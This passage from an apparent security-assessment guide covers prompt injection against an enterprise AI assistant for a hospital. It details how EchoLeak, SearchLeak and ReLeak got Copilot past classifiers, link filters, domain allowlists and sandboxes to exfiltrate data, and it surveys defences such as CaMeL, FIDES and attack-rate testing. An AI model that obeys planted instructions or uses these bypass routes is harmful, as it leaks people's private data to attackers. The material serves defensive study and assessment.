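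Lower success rates are useful, and David C recommends some of the same techniques, including marking external text. But the attacker chooses the wording and can try again. Suppose a planted instruction works once in a hundred attempts, and an attacker sends one email to each of the hospital's 400 users. If the assistant retrieved every email and the attempts were independent, the attacker would have a 98% chance of at least one success, or 33% if the instruction worked once in a thousand attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since wording that fails once will often fail again, but an attacker can vary it.

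Recent evidence also counts against relying on filters. On 3 December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three new attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot. According to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, Copilot rejected a direct instruction in these tests but followed one that looked like a routine business requirement. *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026) adds that the researchers had AI agents write the attempts, analyse Copilot's refusals and adjust the next round, which makes it easy to keep trying. A low attack success rate would therefore be sufficient evidence only if it also held for future attacks.

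David C suggests planning as if a successful injection were as bad as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. On that assumption, an outsider who writes to the clinic secretary at the hospital might obtain everything in the secretary's effective read set. He adds that a language model may be the wrong technology if an organisation cannot tolerate the risk that remains after its controls.

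### Three conditions for theft

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating with the outside. Untrusted content is any text or image in the context window that someone outside the organisation's control could have written. The means of communication is an outbound route, which is any path that can carry data from the context window to someone without permission to read it. People who describe an agent as "read-only" usually assume it lacks at least one of the three.

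An agent built to read protected data has access to private data by design, but it might not be exposed to untrusted content. An agent that answers questions from a staff handbook, which only the personnel department can edit, reads nothing that an outsider wrote. A mail assistant is at the other extreme, because anyone with a staff member's address can send it text.

The term "read-only" is most misleading when it comes to outbound routes. The part of a web address after the site's name can hold almost any text, and the server that receives the request can log it. Suppose the secretary asks about Mrs Hale's appointment, and one of the four emails that the assistant retrieves contains planted instructions. The model writes its usual two sentences and adds an image whose address points to the attacker's server and includes Mrs Hale's diagnosis. When the chat window loads the image, the attacker's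 server logs the diagnosis, even though the assistant has changed nothing at the hospital and has used no tool that sends messages.

Blocking any one of the three conditions prevents this kind of theft, but not every harm. A colleague can still find the salary spreadsheet without a planted instruction. An agent with no outbound route could still follow instructions in an outsider's email and give the secretary a false appointment date.

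Willison lists 14 earlier cases, from April 2023 to February 2025, in products from OpenAI, Google, Amazon, Slack and others. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outbound route. This is sensible, but it leaves the model just as easy to redirect, so the next attacker only has to find another outbound route. This has happened several times recently in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

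### EchoLeak, control by control

EchoLeak is an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, named by the security research team Aim Labs. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists the flaw as CVE-2025-32711. According to Reddy and Gujral, the team reported it privately to Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it in May, and it was made public on 11 June. The attack arrived by email and was "zero-click", meaning that the victim did not have to open the email or click on anything. The victim only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question after the email had arrived.

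The attackers first needed Copilot to retrieve their email, but they couldn't know what the user would ask. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the team sent one long email with sections on many everyday office subjects. After the search software split the email into passages, one passage was likely to be close in topic to whatever the user asked about.

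The first control the researchers had to get past was the injection classifier, a program that examines incoming text. Microsoft intended it to keep planted instructions from reaching the model. They got past it by writing as if to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI. Ravia blames a shortage of realistic examples for training such classifiers. More examples would help, but the underlying difficulty is that office mail is largely requests, and a request to an employee can look just like a request to the employee's AI assistant.

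The next safeguard deleted links to outside sites from Copilot's answers before the user could click on them, so that the model could not pass data out in a web address. The answers use Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, which has more than one way of writing a link. The filter recognised the common form, with the address directly after the link's text, but not the form with the address on a separate line. The researchers used the second form, so the filter did not remove their link.

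The user still has to click a link, so the team turned to images, which a browser loads automatically when it displays the answer. Microsoft's filter also covered images from outside addresses, but images written in the alternative notation got through too, which made the attack zero-click.

The browser then blocked the image because the attackers' server was not on the list of domains from which the page could load images. This list is part of the page's content security policy. But it included some of Microsoft's own services, and the researchers looked for one that would fetch material from elsewhere. A SharePoint service did so only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attackers' site, but a Teams service, which Reddy and Gujral describe as a preview function, had no such requirement. The browser sent its request to Teams, as the policy allowed, and a Teams server, which the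 policy did not restrict, then contacted the attackers' server with the stolen data in the address.

Copilot normally names the documents it used for an answer, which might have drawn the user's attention to a strange email. But the email contained an instruction not to mention it, and Copilot left it out.

Only the classifier had to judge the meaning of language. The link filter and the domain list were ordinary software, and both failed because they covered less than their names suggested. An assessor who reads "external links are removed" in a vendor's document should therefore ask which notations the filter recognises, and whether any allowed site will fetch an address that someone else supplies. Copilot leaked data even though, as Reddy and Gujral point out, it could not send email on its own.

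Ravia knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented EchoLeak. Ravia's company sells a protective product, but the claim is plausible because every control that failed was on Microsoft's side. Customers could still have reduced the loss by shrinking the agent's effective read set, since the attack took whatever was in the context window.

### SearchLeak

In June 2026 Varonis published SearchLeak, a one-click attack on the enterprise version of Copilot's search page. A link to this page could include the text of a search, which Copilot treated as a prompt (Taler, 2026). Tools that screen for suspicious links did not block the link because it led to a genuine Microsoft address. The outsider's text arrived where the user's own question belongs, so a filter that examined only retrieved emails and files would have missed it.

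Copilot's software neutralised images by converting their code into plain text, but only after the answer was complete. Answers are displayed while the model is still writing them, so by then the browser had already requested the image. The domain list failed much as it had in EchoLeak. It included Microsoft's Bing, whose image search fetches whatever address it receives. The demonstration stole only the subject line of an email, but subject lines often contain security codes.

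Varonis had already used the same kind of link against the consumer version of Copilot. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that the safeguards in that version applied only to the first request, so the researchers had Copilot perform each action twice. Microsoft fixed that flaw, and Taler was surprised that the link technique worked in the enterprise product, which has additional safeguards. A vendor's report of a fix may therefore apply to only one of its products.

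Hardwareluxx's *Microsoft 365* dates the fix for SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824) to early June. According to ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, there were no known reports that anyone had exploited the vulnerability.

### ReLeak

In December, Simonovich published three attacks from Cato AI Labs, the current name of the team behind EchoLeak. All three were zero-click and began with an email that Copilot retrieved while handling a normal request, but they differed in how the data left.

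One flaw again used Bing as the outbound route. Copilot put confidential text into an image address, the browser requested the image through Bing, and Bing forwarded the request to the attacker's server. The researchers reported their findings after Microsoft had repaired SearchLeak, so that repair evidently had not closed the route. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Microsoft patched this flaw, CVE-2026-124115, on 15 November.

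Another route used a document that Copilot created, containing a web address with the stolen data in it. The document went into OneDrive or SharePoint, where Microsoft's background software processes new files, and that software opened the address. Antipov reports that in the tests this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if nobody opened the document. The method worked with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files until Microsoft patched CVE-2026-124132 on 11 November.

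The remaining attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs short programs in a sandbox, an environment that should be closed off from everything else. Microsoft promised in its documentation that no network traffic could enter or leave the sandbox. According to TechRadar, settings inside the sandbox directed programs to an intermediary, but Copilot could remove those settings and connect straight to the internet. Microsoft patched this flaw, CVE-2026-78501, on 17 September and rated its severity at 8.6 out of 10.

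Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* places the researchers' reports of the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. The Bing route therefore stayed open for at least 87 days after Microsoft learned of it. Customers could not have known about it during that time, and only limits that did not depend on this flaw could have protected them.

Cato knew of no customers affected by ReLeak, and nobody has reported a real theft through EchoLeak or SearchLeak. This is good news, but the hospital should not infer too much from it, because with the Bing and file routes the request to the attacker's server came from Microsoft's network, so a customer's own firewall log would not have recorded it. Microsoft was better placed to check, and Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed EchoLeak had affected no customers.

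Infosecurity Magazine quotes the Cato researchers as concluding that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security for AI systems and benefits from a pessimistic view. Still, an email could redirect Copilot in January 2025 and again in the summer of 2026, although Microsoft had changed its defences in between.

Other vendors have had similar problems. The Hacker News describes an attack called ZombieAgent, in which planted instructions gave ChatGPT a prepared web address for each letter and digit so that it could send out stolen data one character at a time. Willison also lists GitLab's Duo chatbot among the products in which researchers had found this kind of flaw by June 2025.

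The hospital's assistant cannot create files or run code, so only the Bing attack has a close counterpart there. That attack needed little more than a chat window that displays images. The vendor could add file creation or code execution in an update, so the assessor should record that both are absent and in which version.

### Where an outsider's text can enter

The first inventory lists every place where untrusted content can reach the context window. For the hospital's assistant, it might look like this.

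| Entry point | Who could have written the text | Why an assessor might overlook it |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming email | Anyone who knows or guesses a staff address | Attachments, quoted replies and forwarded messages count too |
| File index | GPs, patients, job applicants, suppliers | A file looks internal once a member of staff has saved it |
| Patient records | Patients and other clinics, through forms and referral letters | The record system has strict access rules, so its contents seem safe |
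| Web search results | Anyone with a website | The user may never see the pages the assistant used |
| Images and scans | Anyone who can send or publish one | The model may read text that people don't notice |
| The user's question | The author of anything the user pastes into it | The software treats the whole question as the user's own |
| Links that open the assistant | Anyone who can send a link to staff | The text arrives as if the user had typed it |
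| Memory, if there is any | The author of anything the assistant has read before | The entry remains after someone deletes its source |
| Tool descriptions | The supplier of each connector | They sit beside the hospital's own instructions |

The file index deserves the most attention because it doesn't show where text came from. A mail server records whether a message came from outside. When a secretary saves the attachment to a shared folder, that record is usually lost, and the ingestion program copies the file's access list but not who wrote its contents. The search software then can't distinguish a job applicant's CV from the hospital's own recruitment policy by origin. The assessor can estimate the size of the problem by counting how many files in a random sample of, say, 200 indexed files contain an outsider's text.

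For several entries, the hospital needs to ask the vendor about memory, about who wrote the tool descriptions, and about whether a link can supply a pre-written question. The hospital can easily test the link if the vendor documents the format, and SearchLeak is a good reason to do so.

### How data can leave

The second inventory lists the outbound routes, including those that nobody designed for sending anything.

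| Outbound route | What sends the data | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Search queries | The web search tool, as soon as the model calls it | The search company |
| Web pages, if the assistant can open them | The tool that requests the page | The owner of the site |
| Images in an answer | The browser, when it displays the answer | The server in the image's address |
| Links in an answer | The user, by clicking | The owner of the linked site |
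| Link previews | Software that fetches a page to show its title or picture | The owner of the linked site |
| Services on allowed domains | A trusted service that fetches other addresses, as Teams and Bing did | Any server that the address names |
| Background services | Virus scanners, indexers and link checkers that open addresses in saved text | Any server that the address names |
| Staff | A person who copies the answer into a letter or email | The recipient |
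| Logs and error reports | The harness, or the vendor's own software | The vendor and its subcontractors |

A search query usually goes to the search company, not the attacker, so it is a poor route for theft. But a query that contains a patient's name and diagnosis is still a disclosure, even without an attacker. Opening a web page is more dangerous because the attacker can own the site and read the request directly.

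The staff route needs no technical flaw. A planted instruction could make the assistant add another patient's details to a draft reply, which a secretary then sends to the GP. Staff may not notice, because a tool that saves them reading time also makes them less likely to check carefully.

Some routes open only after the answer has left the chat window. Willison (2026) describes an agent, Microsoft Copilot Cowork, that could email its own user without approval. Those emails could contain images that loaded from outside servers when the user opened the message, so even an email that stayed in the user's inbox could disclose data. The hospital's assistant cannot send email, but a secretary can paste its answers into a message or save them as a file. The assessor should check each place where staff are likely to put an answer next and find out what opens the addresses in it there.

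Text from every entry point ends up in the same context window, so any entry point can combine with any outbound route. The nine entry points and nine routes above make 81 combinations, but the assessor does not have to test each one, because closing a route closes it for every entry point. That is a practical reason to study the routes closely, especially as the hospital can hardly stop outsiders from writing to it.

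The assessor can check most of the routes without planting any instructions. The hospital sets up a web server, and the assessor directly asks the assistant to show an image from it, with an invented phrase in the image's address. If the phrase appears in the server's log, the route is open. The log also shows which computer made the request, which helps distinguish the user's browser from a preview or background service. The assessor should repeat the test with links and with each notation that the chat window accepts. The assessor should also test an answer that takes a long time to finish, since SearchLeak worked only while the answer was still appearing. The ReLeak file requests arrived up to eight minutes after the chat, so it makes sense to leave the server running overnight.

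The model may refuse to include the image, but one refusal does not show that the chat window would block an image if one appeared. The vendor should be able to test the chat window without the model by feeding a prepared answer directly into a test copy. If the vendor cannot arrange this, the record should list the route as untested rather than closed.

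## Limits that hold when the model is fooled

Once the assessor knows how planted text can enter and how data can leave, they need to find out what would still stop an attack after the model has obeyed the attacker. David C suggested assuming that the attacker controls the agent's tools, and Microsoft's *Information-flow control* advises the same caution about the model's own mistakes. In either case, only a limit outside the model can reduce the harm.

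### Controls that rely on judgement and controls in code

The hospital's assistant might have five protections. Its standing instructions tell the model to ignore commands in emails, the model's developer also trained it to ignore them, and a classifier scans incoming text for attacks. The file store checks the user's token, and the chat window removes images from outside servers.

The instructions, the training and the classifier all depend on a model interpreting text, and the attacker writes part of that text. The token check and the image filter are ordinary code.

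Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, show how this matters even without a planted command. They attacked an agent that had to follow a strict procedure whenever somebody requested information about a person. It had to check who was asking and get consent from the person the information was about. In one attack, an outsider shared a page of true and false statements about a man's health and asked the agent to tidy it by deleting the errors. The agent deleted the false statements, which revealed that the rest were true. It never started the procedure because it didn't recognise the task as a request for information. This attack and two similar ones leaked between 43.8% and 75.6% of the sensitive items, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% for the attacks that the procedure's designers had prepared for.

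David C therefore recommends concentrating on safeguards that don't use a language model and that constrain what the system can do. OpenAI similarly advises businesses that authorisation controls must remain effective when an agent is mistaken or misaligned.

An assessment should list model-based controls separately from controls in code because they need different evidence. Testing can only estimate how often a model-based control works, and the estimate applies to one version of the model and one set of attacks. For a control in code, the assessor can read the rule and check it case by case. Code can fail too, as the lists of allowed domains did in EchoLeak and ReLeak, but it fails where the rule has a gap, which the vendor can close. If a record lists only "five layers of protection", the reader can't tell that one persuasive email might get past three of them.

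### Dropping to the author's privileges

One rule for code to enforce came out of an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. As David C reports it, a model that processes text from some party should keep only that party's privileges. In the notation used for the permitted read set, this amounts to:

session privileges = P(user) ∩ P(author 1) ∩ P(author 2) ∩ …

Here P is what each person may do, and the authors are everyone whose text is in the context window.

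In the clinic secretary's session, the first search returns the GP's email. The GP has no account at the hospital, so the assistant would immediately lose access to the file index and the patient records, and couldn't finish answering the question about Mrs Hale. If the assistant followed an instruction planted in the email, it would have nothing left to search.

If the assistant reads Mrs Hale's record before the email, the diagnosis is already in the context window when the privileges drop. The harness then also has to remove every means of sending data out, including the display of images.

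The rule, applied strictly, would also restrict a consultant's session to a porter's privileges whenever the assistant read an email from the porter. A hospital would more likely use two levels, staff and outsiders. Even then, the harness needs information on who wrote each text, and the file index usually doesn't record that.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) asks for less. It lists three properties, and an agent should have no more than two of them in one session:

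- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three shouldn't operate autonomously and requires at least human approval or another reliable check. The rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) welcomed the addition of "change state" because it covers harms other than theft.

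The hospital's assistant has all three, because its web searches and the images in its chat window count as external communication. One remedy, drawn from Meta's example of a travel assistant, is to allow web requests only to addresses from trusted sources and never to addresses the agent constructed. Both restrictions are needed, since a ban on constructed addresses alone would not have stopped the ZombieAgent attack, which used ready-made ones.

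An agent can also change configuration during a session. It could search the web first, then lose its connection before it opens any private data. The disconnection has to be permanent because the web pages, and any instructions in them, remain in the context window.

Meta's diagram originally marked the combination of A (untrusted input) and C (the ability to change state) as "safe". Willison later objected, in a comment on *New prompt injection papers*, that this combination can do harm even without private data. For example, an agent that reads messages from the public and edits the hospital's website could publish false opening hours. Meta accepted the objection and changed the diagram.

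The other pairs also have problems. With A and B, the false appointment date is still possible, and Meta does not include such misinformation among the harms the rule prevents. An agent with B and C can send private data to the wrong person by mistake, even without an attacker. The rule is a quick way to find designs too dangerous to run unsupervised, but a design that passes still needs the rest of the assessment.

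### Design patterns for an agent that reads

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the principle that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any consequential action. It describes six designs that achieve this to different degrees by restricting what the agent can do.

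| Pattern | How it works | What planted text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results, but the user's own prompt may contain an attack |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any results | Change the content that those calls carry |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted value, such as yes or no | Falsify the value for its own document |
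| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Distort what the reading model writes |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and reading models | Distort the content that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's prompt once it has served its purpose | Attack through retrieved documents |

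An action selector would be little use to the hospital because its staff want answers drawn from the documents. Map-reduce suits questions such as "Which of these 40 letters ask for a new date?" With this design, a planted instruction in one letter could at worst put that letter on the list or keep it off.

For most correspondence, a fixed plan or a dual model is more suitable. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examined a mail and calendar assistant and judged that its choice of actions should rarely depend on what an outsider wrote, so either design would preserve most of its usefulness. The main weakness they found is that the reading model, though it has no tools, still has whatever sensitive data it received, and the attacker can influence its output.

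This weakness is more serious for a read-only agent than for most others, because its answer is its most important output. If the reading model receives both the GP's email and Mrs Hale's record, the theft through an image address is still possible. To prevent it, the hospital would have to give the email and the record to separate reading models, or make the chat window display only plain text.

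### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is the best-known version of "code then execute". For the secretary's question, the planning model might write this program:

```
letters = mailbox.search("Hale appointment")
replies = files.search("Hale appointment letter")
visit   = records.next_appointment("Hale")
answer  = reader("Did we reply, and what did we say?",
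                 letters, replies, visit)
show(answer)
```

1. The planning model sees the secretary's question and the descriptions of the tools. It writes the whole program before anything has retrieved an email.
2. Ordinary software runs the program line by line and stores each result in a variable. The planning model can refer to `letters` by name but never sees the contents.
3. Where the task requires understanding text, the program calls a quarantined model, here named `reader`, which has no tools.
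4. Every value carries labels that record whether its source is trusted and who may read it. When the program derives one value from others, the new value takes on their restrictions. The software checks the labels before each tool call.

A planted instruction in the GP's email can distort `answer`, but it can't add a line that searches the personnel files.

CaMeL makes the assistant less flexible. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) notes that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return. In the original session, the assistant searched the file index only after finding no reply in the mailbox. The program above has to search both every time, so it may read more protected data than the question needs.

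On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, designs of this kind reduced the task completion rate by up to 30%. Kolluri and colleagues consider the usual comparison unfair because it counts a defended agent's task as failed if the agent would have needed a person's approval, but lets the undefended agent take any action without approval. The criticism is reasonable for agents that send messages and make payments. It is less relevant to the hospital, where the defense is more likely to leave the assistant unable to answer a question.

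### Information-flow control

CaMeL's labels come from information-flow control, the older technique that can also limit compositional leakage. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, an agent built on the same basis but more flexible than CaMeL. Each piece of data has an integrity label, trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label, which can be the set of people allowed to read it. Data derived from several sources is untrusted if any source is, and only people allowed to read every source may read the derived data.

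The label on the secretary's answer would develop as follows.

1. The mailbox returns the GP's email: untrusted, readers {secretary, GP}.
2. The file index returns the hospital's letter: trusted, readers {secretary, consultant, clinic manager}.
3. The record system returns the appointment: trusted, readers {secretary, consultant}.
4. The quarantined model writes an answer from all three. Its label is untrusted, with readers {secretary}, the only person in all three sets.
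5. The chat window may show the text to the secretary. An image address containing part of the answer would send it to an outside server, whose owner is not in the set, so the software refuses to load the image.

The same arithmetic can prevent leaks that involve no attacker. Microsoft gives the example of an agent answering Alex's mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has also emailed him. A reply based on both emails has the label {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own.

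FIDES combines two policies. The agent may take a consequential action only if untrusted text did not influence the decision, and it may send data only to people who are allowed to read it. For an agent that reads protected data, the policy on sending matters more. Costa and colleagues point out that this policy limits what an attacker can obtain, although the attacker can still influence the agent.

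Unlike CaMeL, FIDES can adjust its plan to what it finds. The planning model can query the quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer, for example to a yes or no on whether an email contains a meeting request. A yes or no carries one bit, which is too little to hold a planted instruction. The planning model can also open the full text, but the session then becomes untrusted and can no longer use some tools.

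Costa and colleagues tested the design on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now an old model. Planted instructions succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks turned off, and never with the checks on. Hiding untrusted text from the planning model therefore stopped most of the attacks, and the checks in code stopped the rest.

Without attacks, the ordinary agent completed 75% of the office tasks, and FIDES with its checks completed 59%. In banking, the figures were 98.8% and 52.5%. Many of the banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Only 5% of the office tasks depended on retrieved data in this way, and the hospital's work is closer to the office tasks. A stronger model raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

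Some leaks remain possible because FIDES doesn't track indirect flows of information. Blocking them all would make most tools unusable. For example, if an agent opens a certain public page only for patients with cancer, the page's owner can learn a diagnosis from the visit, even though the request contains no patient data. By default, FIDES also checks only tool calls and treats the answer to the user as harmless. Step 5 above therefore works only if the developer extends the policy to the chat window, which is the hospital's most important outbound route.

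Shim and colleagues developed a related defence, FLOWSEAL, against requests that contain no planted command. Ordinary code intercepts every outgoing call and identifies which protected records the agent has read. If the recipient is neither approved nor banned, a separate model decides whether the outgoing text reveals anything from those records. Leakage fell to between 0% and 3.3%, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. FLOWSEAL needs two entries in an assessment record, one for the interception, which always happens, and one for the decision about the text, which depends on a model's judgement.

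### Use in production

Information-flow control has begun to reach commercial tools. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available as an experimental feature in the company's Agent Framework. GitHub's command-line coding agent also has experimental support, though Microsoft says this support does not yet cover all tools. Neither announcement gives figures for how many attacks were blocked or how often work was interrupted in real use, so the benchmark results are still the best evidence.

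The Agent Framework treats data from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public by default. If the hospital's developers forgot to label the file index, the software would treat an applicant's CV as trusted and a disciplinary letter as public, and both checks would pass. Microsoft is considering stricter defaults.

Labels can also be wrong. GitHub's connector marks everything from a private code repository as trusted, but an employee may have pasted an outsider's text there, just as hospital staff save outsiders' letters in shared folders.

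### When a long session is summarised

A long conversation eventually fills the context window. The harness then has a model summarise the earlier turns and continues from the summary, a step called compaction. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) examines how compaction affects defences that work out an agent's permissions from the user's request. One such defence, Progent, writes a list of permitted tool calls, and ordinary code enforces the list.

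The harnesses of two widely used coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, inserted the summary as a user message at all 1,108 automatic compactions that the researchers recorded. Progent then cannot distinguish the user's words from the summarising model's. In one example, a user asked a banking agent about spending in March, and a transaction record contained an instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocked the payment because the user's question didn't require one. After compaction, the summary listed the blocked payment as unfinished work, and Progent issued a new permission for it.

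Strong summarising models usually flagged planted commands but rarely flagged false data. In another test, the user named the landlord's account, a planted notice gave a different one, and the user later asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions based on the user's own words never allowed payment to the attacker's account, while permissions based on the summary allowed it in 91% of cases when one model wrote them and 59% when another did.

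The researchers had changed Progent to write new permissions for every request. The developers' version, which writes them once per session, is less exposed but completed only 12% of later tasks, compared with 68% for the modified one. Fei and colleagues propose keeping an authenticated, word-for-word copy of the user's messages and deriving permissions only from that. None of 40 attempted attacks on this design succeeded, but it still treats text that a user pastes into a message as the user's own.

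For the hospital, delegated identity still works after compaction because the file store checks a token and never receives the conversation. Limits based on the request or on labels may be lost. The assessor should ask whether a summary keeps the strictest label of everything it summarises, and test this by planting a false statement early in a conversation long enough to trigger compaction.

### Human approval

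Many designs fall back on asking a person for approval. Code can guarantee that the prompt appears, but the protection then depends on the person's attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approved 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably safe, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. More worrying is a test with disguised dangerous commands, in which people caught 143 of 1,053 (13.6%), according to the website Hyrax, which reports Anthropic's results. The share they blocked fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

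An automatic classifier caught 89% of the same commands. Anthropic makes the classifier and was explaining a decision to rely on it, and the test used programming commands, so the results may not apply to hospital correspondence. They do show that human approval is not necessarily the strongest layer, although the classifier is still a model-based control.

If the hospital's assistant asked for approval before every search, the question about Mrs Hale would require three approvals. With 400 users each asking ten such questions a day, staff would face 12,000 prompts. Many products avoid this by letting agents read freely and asking for approval only before an action that changes something. Under that rule, the hospital's assistant would never ask, even while an image carried a diagnosis to an outside server.

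Approval works better when requests are rare and informative. Kolluri and colleagues found that, with one model, FIDES needed about 19 approvals across the benchmark tasks it completed, while an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48. They also let users approve a source instead of each action. If a harmless email contains a list of ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once rather than approve ten tool calls. This is convenient, but a user who vouches carelessly authorises all ten. The prompt should at least show where the text came from and who would receive the data. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that even a careful reader can miss data hidden in characters that don't appear on the screen.

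### Two designs for the hospital assistant

The hospital could start by removing the web search tool and having the chat window show answers as plain text. Code would build links to hospital documents from their file numbers, so the model could never write an address. This removes property C from the Rule of Two, except that data could still leave through the vendor's own logs or whatever staff copy out by hand.

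Staff would lose web searches within the conversation, for example to find a surgery's new address. They would also lose images of scanned letters and clickable links in quoted emails. A separate assistant with web access and no hospital data could run the searches instead, although staff might paste patients' details into it.

The other design is a fixed plan with a quarantined reading model. The assistant could still answer the question about Mrs Hale, a little more slowly. Staff could no longer ask open-ended questions such as "Why did this referral take four months?", where a name in one letter determines which folder to search next, and would have to ask a series of narrower ones instead. They also couldn't tell the assistant to follow whatever instructions an email contains.

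A fixed plan stops an email from widening the search, but the reading model can still put an image in its answer, so this design also needs the closed display. The closed display is useful on its own and much cheaper to build, so the hospital should build it first. Before adding fixed plans, the hospital could take 200 real questions from a trial and count those for which someone could write the searches in advance. If that is nearly all of them, staff would lose little under fixed plans.

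### What to document for each limit

Each limit needs its own entry, including what happens when the limit fails, which is the detail people most often leave out. A limit fails closed if the agent stops when the limit breaks, and fails open if the agent carries on without it. The defence that Fei and colleagues propose fails closed, because an error in any check leaves the agent with no permitted calls.

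| Limit | What enforces it | What it blocks | What it leaves open | What happens when it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore commands in emails | The model | Some crude attacks | Any wording that persuades the model | The agent continues, and nobody receives a warning |
| Delegated identity | The file store, in code | Files the user can't open | Everything the user can open | Closed if a missing token returns nothing, open if the connector falls back on a service account |
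| Plain-text display | The chat window, in code | Images and links that carry data out | False answers, and text that staff copy | Open if an update adds a notation that the filter doesn't recognise |
| Fixed plan | The software that runs the plan | Searches that a planted instruction adds | Distorted answers | Closed if the software rejects unplanned calls, open if it lets the model replan after reading |
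| Label check | The policy engine, in code | Data going to people who may not read it | Indirect flows and wrong labels | Open for any source that counts as public by default |
| Human approval | The user | Requests that the user recognises as wrong | Hidden data and habitual clicking | The action goes ahead with a person's name attached |

The assessor can check the last column by working in a copy of the system, disabling one component at a time (for example, by removing a label or letting a token expire), and then asking the assistant an ordinary question. If the assistant answers as usual, the control fails open, and the assessor should record who would notice and how soon.

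## Testing resistance to planted instructions, and reading the results

Testers measure how well the model or an injection classifier resists planted instructions by planting some and counting how often they work. The result is an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. If 6 of 300 planted emails get the assistant to send a diagnosis to an outside server, the rate is 2%.

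Such rates, which vendors now publish and buyers compare, depend on the test as much as on the model. A different test can change the rate from nearly zero to over 90%.

### What changes the rate

The success rate of attacks depends partly on the attacker's goal. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives results for five goals. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger. The most elaborate was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. Attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but much less often when the goal was to steal files. Even a low success rate for stealing diagnoses should concern the hospital more than a high rate for sending harmless emails, and the average doesn't show either rate.

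The rate also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. Some testers report the share of single attempts that succeed. Others let the attacker try each scenario many times and report the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works. VentureBeat cited Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 as an example. When the model operated a graphical interface by reading the screen and clicking, the success rate was 17.8% for single attempts and 78.6% after 200 attempts.

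The agent's tools and surroundings matter too. In a constrained coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts.

A test can cover the model alone or the whole product. Anthropic's additional safeguards reduced the 78.6% rate to 57.1%, so a rate for the bare model may overstate the product's risk. It may also miss risks that the product adds, such as a link that fills in the user's question.

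The largest differences come from adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in the light of how the particular defence responds.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark from ETH Zurich. AgentDojo gives an agent an ordinary task, but the data the agent reads contains a planted instruction to do something else. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. According to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, which documents the version in a British government test suite, the benchmark measures usefulness as well as resistance.

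CAISI used AgentDojo to test an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the most resistant models. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI's staff and red-teamers (people who attack a system to test it) from Britain's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model, developing them on a random selection of the simulated office tasks and testing them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the travel, banking and messaging settings, so the model's weakness was not limited to a few tasks.

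That model dates from October 2024, so neither percentage describes a current agent. But both tests used the same model, and a buyer who saw only the 11% would have badly misjudged its resistance to planted instructions.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences. The original papers for most of these had reported attack success rates near zero. A program repeatedly proposed attacks, scored how close each came to the goal, and used the best to write the next batch. The researchers also held an online contest with over 500 human participants.

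| Kind of defence | Defences attacked | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording that marks trusted text or repeats the user's request | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95%, compared with as little as 1% for AgentDojo's fixed attacks |
| Prompt wording optimised against jailbreaks | RPO | 96% to 98% |
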